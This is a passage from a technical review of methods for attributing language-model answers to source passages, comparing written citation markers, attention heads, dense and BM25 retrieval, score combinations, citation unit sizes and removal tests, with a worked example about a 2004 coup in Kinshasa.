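OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the citations. For recall, a statement earns 1 point if its cited sentences fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A statement without citations earns 1 if it needs none, as with an introductory remark, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. The benchmark combines recall and precision into an F1 score for each answer and averages these scores across answers.

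| Model | All tasks: written | All tasks: BGE-M3 | All tasks: one head | HotpotQA: written | HotpotQA: BGE-M3 | HotpotQA: one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 | 9.2 | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 34.2 | 55.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 53.0 | 73.3 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | – | 86.4 | 60.3 | – | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6 | 68.2 | – | 53.5 | 47.9 | – |
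| GPT-4o | 65.6 | – | – | 53.4 | – | – |

The single head had the best F1 for every model the researchers tried it on. With LongCite-8B, a Llama model trained to write citations, it beat the model's own markers by 14 points. This comparison is better than those with models without that training, because both methods scored answers to the same citation prompt, while the other models' written citations came with different answers.

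The figures for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and LongCite-8B's written citations are identical to those in the original 2024 LongCite paper, so the researchers probably copied them. The GPT-4o judge may have changed since then. When Chuang and colleagues re-evaluated LongCite-8B for SelfCite, they got 73.8 instead of 72.0, a difference too small to erase a 14-point lead.

The low scores for prompted models also reflect a difficult format. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 78.7 on CiteControl, where it only had to put a passage number after a short answer. It scored 19.7 on LongBench-Cite, where it had to wrap every statement in tags and give ranges of sentence numbers, with one example to learn from. The lower score is a poor guide to how well it would cite numbered passages.

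Matching with BGE-M3 was also at a disadvantage. The researchers compared each clause of the answer with the source sentences, without adding the question, and cited only sentences with a cosine similarity above 0.70. In the striding-lion panel example, no sentence reached that threshold, so the method cited nothing. Always citing the two best matches might have found part of the evidence. Qwen3-8B's written citations for the same answer included four sentences but missed both essential ones.

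The researchers also used the BGE-M3 encoder to choose the attention head. This doesn't explain the head's lead, because a head that copied BGE-M3 perfectly would only have produced the same citations. But it does affect what the result means, because the selection favored a head that attends to text resembling the answer, and the judge then checked whether that text supports the answer.

Neither step tests whether the model used the source text, and the paper's appendices add only plots of the head's attention for two clauses and a discussion of two example answers. The manuscript also shows signs of careless preparation, so its results need replication. GovReport offers a partial check because Buchmann and Gurevych also used it. With Llama-3.1-8B, attention beat dense retrieval on GovReport by 2.8 points in this study and by 4.1 in theirs, although the two studies used different heads,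 retrievers and judges.

### What citation prompts cost the answer

Asking a model for citations can make the answer itself worse. In *Reading Citations from Attention*, GPT-4o rated answers from the same models with and without a citation prompt.

| Model | Without citation prompt | With citation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 |
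| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| LongCite-8B | 67.6 | 71.7 |

Three of the models lost 7 to 9 points. The two newest, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed by less than two, so the loss may be disappearing as models get better at following formats. LongCite-8B did better with the citation prompt, as expected, since its training examples all had that form.

Prompt wording may explain some of the loss. Only the prompt that didn't ask for citations told the model to answer in detail, so the cited answers may have been shorter. Attention-based and retrieval-based citation avoid this loss because they need no citation prompt.

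### Why the studies seem to disagree about multi-hop questions

On MuSiQue, Dragon beat the best attention method for five of the six models. On HotpotQA, whose questions also combine several facts, the single head beat BGE-M3 by 17 to 21 points, and *Reading Citations from Attention* presents complex reasoning as a strength of attention. However, attention scored lowest on HotpotQA for all four models in that paper. Such questions were therefore difficult for attention in both studies, and the results differ only on whether retrieval does better.

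The difference in queries partly explains the results. Dragon searched with the question and the answer, while BGE-M3 searched with only a clause of the answer, so it couldn't use names in the question to find the earlier passages.

The answers also differed in length. MuSiQue's reference answers average 2.3 words, and the prompt called for a phrase at most. LongBench-Cite called for detailed answers, which tend to repeat the question, as the answer about the striding lion did. This repetition helps attention find the earlier steps.

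An incomplete citation can also score much higher on judged support than on recall against the list of required passages. Suppose a method cites only [4] for the date of the coup. Its recall against the list is 0.5. If the answer reads "The coup took place on 28 March 2004", a judge that sees only this statement and passage [4] would probably find full support and give an F1 of 1. If the answer also says that the coup happened in the capital of the DR Congo, a strict judge would give 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision, an F1 of 0.67. A judge that already knows that Kinshasa is the capital might still give full marks.

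A direct test would have a model answer MuSiQue questions in full sentences, give both methods the question, and compare their citations with the list of required passages. Until someone runs this test, the HotpotQA results are weak evidence that attention recovers whole chains of facts.

### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, made a related comparison between having a model cite while it writes and adding citations to a finished draft. They used Llama-3.1-8B for nearly all methods and tested on four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite, REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most.

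The most informative comparison is between the two retrieval-augmented versions, which used the same kind of search to select evidence before prompting the model but differed in when the model added citations. "Correctness" here means the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Dataset | Correctness: during | Correctness: after | Coverage: during | Coverage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
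| ALCE | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Citing during writing had higher correctness on three datasets, though by only 0.01 on REASONS. The case for citing afterwards rests on coverage, which Saxena and colleagues define as the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. They define recall in almost the same way, yet on FEVER a method that reasons through the evidence before citing had a recall of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.27. They don't explain the difference, so coverage is a weak basis for choosing a method.

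Other results are also hard to interpret. Citing afterwards without retrieval reached a correctness of 0.88 on ALCE, more than twice the score of the best method with retrieval, and the paper doesn't discuss this. The prompt for that version was to answer and insert the citations in a single response, so it barely differs from citing during writing. LongCite-8B had a correctness of 0.13 on LongBench-Cite, but an F1 of 72.0 on the same benchmark when GPT-4o judges the citations. Scores from the two studies can't be compared even where the model and the benchmark are the same.

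Citing afterwards did modestly better in the human ratings. Two annotators checked 100 examples for each method on each dataset. They found every claim supported in 78% of the responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. They found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. These averages include the versions without retrieval, and in some datasets the answers themselves differed, so the timing of the citations may not explain the gaps.

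The clearest finding is that, on FEVER, adding retrieval affected correctness several times more than the timing of citations did. Retrieval raised correctness from 0.27 to 0.77 when the model cited during writing and from 0.21 to 0.67 when it cited afterwards.

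## Combining scores, deciding what to cite and reading disagreements

When an answer depended on a chain of facts, attention was better at finding the passage that contains the answer, and dense retrieval was better at finding the earlier passages in the chain. A system that uses both scores may therefore find evidence that one score alone would miss, if it can put them on a common scale.

### A weighted average of the scores

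Adding the raw scores doesn't work. In the coup example, a marker's score lies between 0 and 1 and head A's highest attention score is 0.55, while BM25 goes up to 15.0, so a plain sum would mostly reproduce BM25's ranking. Buchmann and Gurevych use a weighted average instead:

$$M^{\Omega}(r, s) = \sum_i w_i\, M^i(r, s) + b$$

Here $M^i$ is the score from method $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which also converts the method's units. The weights come from a linear model fitted to the scores on training questions, separately for each language model and dataset. The constant $b$ is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

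Suppose a model answers "28 March 2004 [4] [3]", and the fitted weights are 0.3 for the marker, 0.5 for attention and 0.04 for BM25:

| Passage | Marker | Attention | BM25 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] Brazzaville | 0 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 0.37 |
| [2] Kinshasa is the capital | 0 | 0.15 | 13.1 | 0.60 |
| [3] Festival | 0.70 | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.48 |
| [4] Coup | 0.81 | 0.55 | 15.0 | 1.12 |

The model cited the festival and left out the capital. The weighted sum corrects this only if the marker's weight is below about 0.47. Above that, [3] scores higher than [2]. The right weight depends on how reliable a model's markers are, so weights fitted for one model may work poorly for another.

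Because BM25 scores grow with the number of matching query words, a weight learned on short questions gives BM25 too much influence on long ones. A builder can divide each question's BM25 scores by the highest one, but then the top passage always gets 1, even if it barely matches.

### What the combination gained

Buchmann and Gurevych tested the written markers combined with the two retrievers, the markers combined with the three attention methods, and all six scores together. The table compares some of these combinations with the best single method for each model. "Overall" covers CiteControl and the two datasets with longer answers, QASPER and GovReport.

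| Model | Overall: written markers | Overall: best single method | Overall: all six | CiteControl: best single method | CiteControl: markers and retrieval | CiteControl: all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.1 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
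| Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 76.7 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Combining all six scores gave the best overall average for every model. (The published overall averages seem to count the average of each group of datasets as an extra dataset. A plain mean over the six datasets would be 70.0 for Llama-3.1-8B's written markers and 86.1 for the combination, and the combination would still come first for every model.)

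The gains over single methods came mostly from questions that need several passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combination raised the best single-method score from 72.7 to 80.9 on MuSiQue and from 78.2 to 86.0 on NeoQA. On CiteControl, combining only markers and retrieval came within about three points of combining all six scores for the smallest Llama model, came within about one point for the other two, and did at least as well for the Qwen3 models. A builder whose system gives short answers and has no access to attention can therefore get most of the benefit from markers and retrieval.

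On QASPER and GovReport, however, where answers are longer, combining all six scores did slightly worse than the best attention method for every model, by less than two points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combination averaged 74.8, compared with 76.4 for AT2 alone. Markers and retrieval together averaged 70.4, below Dragon's 71.7 without the markers.

A weighted average could always match its best component by giving the others a weight of zero, so part of the shortfall must come from the fitting. An ordinary linear fit minimizes error across the labels of all passages, while the test counts only the two highest-ranked passages. The researchers also refitted these weights on automatic judges' verdicts, some of which are wrong.

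### How much two methods can add to each other

Combining two methods helps only if each finds evidence that the other misses. Buchmann and Gurevych measure this with the oracle improvement bound. For each question $i$, let $E_i^{b \to a}$ be the required passages that method $b$ cites and method $a$ could add by dropping wrong citations. With $E_i^*$ as the required passages, the possible improvement of $a$ is

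$$I_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_i |E_i^{b \to a}|}{\sum_i |E_i^*|}, \qquad \text{OIB} = \min(I_{b \to a},\, I_{a \to b})$$

Suppose a set of questions requires 100 passages. Attention finds 80 of them and retrieval finds 70, including 60 that attention also finds. Retrieval can then add 10 passages to attention's 80, and attention can add 20 to retrieval's 70. The bound is the smaller gain, 10% of the required passages, because combining the methods can't improve on the better one by more than that. If attention had found all 70 of retrieval's passages, the bound would be zero, however good retrieval was by itself. The bound is called an "oracle" bound because it assumes the system always knows which method is right.

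QASPER and GovReport have no complete lists of evidence, so for these datasets the researchers count the statements that one method's citations support and the other's don't. The highest bound for any pair of methods was considerably lower on GovReport than on the other datasets, except RepliQA, where every method is nearly perfect. The methods therefore succeed and fail on mostly the same GovReport summary sentences, so combining them would gain little.

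On QASPER the bound was higher, but the combination still didn't always help. Buchmann and Gurevych point out that the best method depends on the type of question, while the combination uses the same weights for every type. Since attention does worse on yes-or-no questions, a separate set of weights for those would be a simple remedy to try.

For these two datasets, the number isn't a strict upper bound. Suppose a statement needs both [2] and [4]. Attention cites [4] and [1], and retrieval cites [2] and [3]. Neither method cites both needed sources, so the statement adds nothing to the number, but a combined ranking could still put [2] and [4] on top.

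### How many passages to cite

A system has to turn its ranking into a list of citations. The benchmark tests fixed the length of that list in advance. On CiteControl, the length was based on the known number of required passages, which a deployed system doesn't have.

A fixed number of citations can be too low or too high. Two citations cover at most half of a four-step chain, but one is unnecessary if a single passage states the answer, and both are wrong if no passage supports the statement. A builder could instead cite one more passage than the model's own markers do, because incompletely cited MuSiQue answers were typically about one citation short. This rule is untested, and it wouldn't help on NeoQA, where some models cited enough passages but chose the wrong ones.

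A threshold lets the number of citations vary. In the weighted example, any threshold between 0.48 and 0.60 selects only [2] and [4]. That range is narrow, and another question may need a different threshold if its wording raises every BM25 score. A threshold set relative to the highest score adjusts for such shifts, but it can drop implicit evidence, as the single-head method's cutoff did with [2].

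Abstention means citing nothing when no passage scores high enough. This is right for transition sentences and unsupported claims, but a reader can't tell these from each other or from claims whose evidence the system overlooked. An interface could mark uncited factual claims with "no supporting passage found" and leave other sentences unmarked. If the minimum score is too high, many correct answers will carry that warning.

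Another option is to add passages from the top of the ranking until an entailment model, given the question, classifies the answer as supported by the cited passages together. In the coup example, a strict model would require both [2] and [4], but one that fills in the capital from its training data may accept the answer before both are cited. Whichever rule a builder chooses, its settings need testing on labeled questions that were not used to fit the weights.

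### The size of the cited unit

Shorter citations should be quicker to check but may be harder for models to produce. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the documents of LongBench-Cite into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and gave them to four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Citing two eight-sentence units covers far more text than citing two sentences, so they compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

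Citation F1 was highest with units of four to eight sentences in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of text, and with larger units in the other four. Compared with the smallest unit available, the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. For Llama-3.3-70B statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with eight-sentence units. The best size also depended on the task. When this model cited 16 to 31 sentences, F1 was highest with four-sentence units for HotpotQA answers and with sixteen-sentence units for GovReport summaries.

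The benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The judge counts a unit as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favors large units. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which doesn't have this bias, usually fell at the largest sizes. That shows larger isn't always better, but the bias could still account for some of the gain from one sentence to eight. Matching the amount of cited text may also distort the comparison. A statement can cite eight sentences with one eight-sentence unit, but it needs eight separate citations if each covers one sentence. Statements with that many citations are unusual, and may be harder to support or more carelessly cited.

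The researchers used half of the questions to choose one unit size for each dataset. On the other half, F1 was 16% to 30% higher with that size than with single sentences. Answer correctness changed little between single sentences and the size with the best citations, by −2.3% to +4.4%, so a builder can choose the size that gives the best citations. The researchers didn't measure how long readers take to check citations, but while labeling 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and they had to search for the relevant part in units of sixteen or more.

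These results are about citations that models write. Attention and retrieval scores don't require the model to write a citation, so a system can score single sentences and display the surrounding paragraph.

### What each method needs

The table lists what each method requires, where a "run" is one pass of the language model over the prompt and the finished answer.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Extra computation per answer |
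|---|---|---|---|
| Written markers, ranked by order | Text | A few examples in the prompt | None |
| Written markers, scored by probability | Token probabilities | A few examples in the prompt | None |
| Equal-weight attention | Internal computations | None | At most one run |
| QRHead | Internal computations | About 150 questions with known evidence per dataset | At most one run |
| AT2 | Internal computations | 2,000 prompts and about 64,000 runs, without labels | At most one run |
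| BM25 | Text | Word counts from a reference collection | Very little |
| Dense retrieval | Text | A trained encoder | Encoding the query and any new passages |
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed text | None | One run per passage, plus one |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed text | None | About 32 runs |

A combination needs everything its components need, plus labeled questions for fitting the weights.

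Two methods can reduce the computation needed for the removal tests in the last two rows. According to Liu and colleagues, reusing stored computations halves the work of leave-one-out without changing its results. They also used a small model to discard half of the sources before the large model tested the rest, which kept about 90% of the important sources on HotpotQA.

Providers of closed models give builders less and less of this access. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, builders can request token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Google withdrew token probabilities about a year after introducing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing, in *Missing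 logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

Anthropic's citation feature provides generation-based citations without scores or probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, Claude writes citations in a fixed internal format, which the interface converts into the cited text and its location. The interface splits ordinary documents into sentences but leaves custom blocks as they are, so a builder can test larger units. A builder who requests probabilities through Anthropic's version of OpenAI's interface may not notice that they are missing. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, and a 2025 version of the page listed token probabilities among them.

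With many closed models, a builder has only the written citations and retrieval scores. The builder can still combine the two by giving each cited passage a 1 and every other passage a 0, though Buchmann and Gurevych tested only markers with probabilities. For a removal test, the builder can delete a passage, ask the question again several times and count how often the same answer returns. If the answer appears in 18 of 20 runs with [4] and in 5 of 20 without it, the passage clearly matters, but a change from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

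### Working through a disagreement

Suppose the prompt for the coup question contains two different passages. Passage [1] now reports a coup attempt in Lubumbashi on another date, and [2] calls Kinshasa "the seat of government of the DRC", which has no informative word in common with the question. The model again answers "28 March 2004 [4] [3]". The scores, all invented, are:

| Passage | Marker | Attention | BM25 |
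|---|---|---|---|
| [1] Coup attempt in Lubumbashi | 0 | 0.02 | 15.2 |
| [2] Kinshasa is the seat of government | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| [3] Festival in Kinshasa, March 2004 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 6.2 |
| [4] Coup in Kinshasa, 28 March 2004 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 15.0 |

All three scores are high for [4], but they could also be high if the model had recalled the date from memory. The builder therefore runs removal tests and gets these results:

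| Passages removed | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| All | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| [4] | 0.12 | 2.01 |
| [3] | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| [3] and [4] | 0.11 | 2.10 |
| [1] | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| [2] | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The builder should remove all passages first, because this shows whether the other tests can be informative. Here the probability falls to 0.04, so the model depends on the prompt for the date. If it had stayed at 0.88, the builder would have to change the date in [4] instead and see whether the answer changes to match.

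When the answer cites [3] but attention to [3] is low, the model may have written the marker because "March 2004" in [3] matches its answer, or because it tends to write the number 3. It may also have taken the month and year from [3], with the information reaching the answer through the tokens of [4]. Removing only [3] can't settle this, since [4] gives the same month and year. It is better to compare removing [4] with removing both. The answer's probability is 0.12 without [4] and 0.11 without either, so [3] contributes almost nothing even when [4] is gone. Scoring the tokens of "March 2004" separately would make the test more sensitive.

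A larger difference would still be ambiguous, because it would show only that the model can rely on [3] when [4] is missing. The test also doesn't show why the model wrote the marker. To find out, the builder can delete "March 2004" from the festival passage or renumber the passages, and see whether the citation changes.

**High retrieval score with no other sign.** Passage [1] matches the question's topic, but a reader can rule it out as support because it is about Lubumbashi, which isn't the capital. It may still have influenced the answer. Removing it raises the answer's probability by 0.03, which would fit a distractor that made another date slightly more likely. But the change is small, and deleting any text shifts the position of what follows, which could also change the probability. The builder should compare the change with the effect of removing an unrelated passage of the same length.

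A second passage reporting the Kinshasa coup could have the same pattern of scores even if the model did not use it. That passage would deserve a citation. Removing both it and [4] would show whether it can replace [4], but not whether the model used it when both were present.

**Attention without word overlap.** Passage [2] may be the implicit evidence that connects the capital to Kinshasa, or the heads may attend to it only because it repeats the name. A dense retriever can match "seat of government" with "capital", so it provides a first check that takes little compute. Removing the passage is a more direct test. Without [2], the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, which suggests that the passage helped the model reach it.

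A real model probably learned in training that Kinshasa is the capital, so removing [2] might not change the answer even if the model took the fact from [2]. The builder can instead edit [2] to name Lubumbashi as the seat of government. If the answer changes to the date in [1], the model uses the passage for this step. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may rely on the passage when it is true and on its training when the passage is false.

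Models that reason before they answer complicate all these tests. If the reasoning contains "28 March 2004" and the builder leaves it in place, removing [4] will hardly change the answer's probability. The builder therefore has to rerun the reasoning after each removal, and because the reasoning varies from run to run, it takes several runs to tell a passage's effect from chance.
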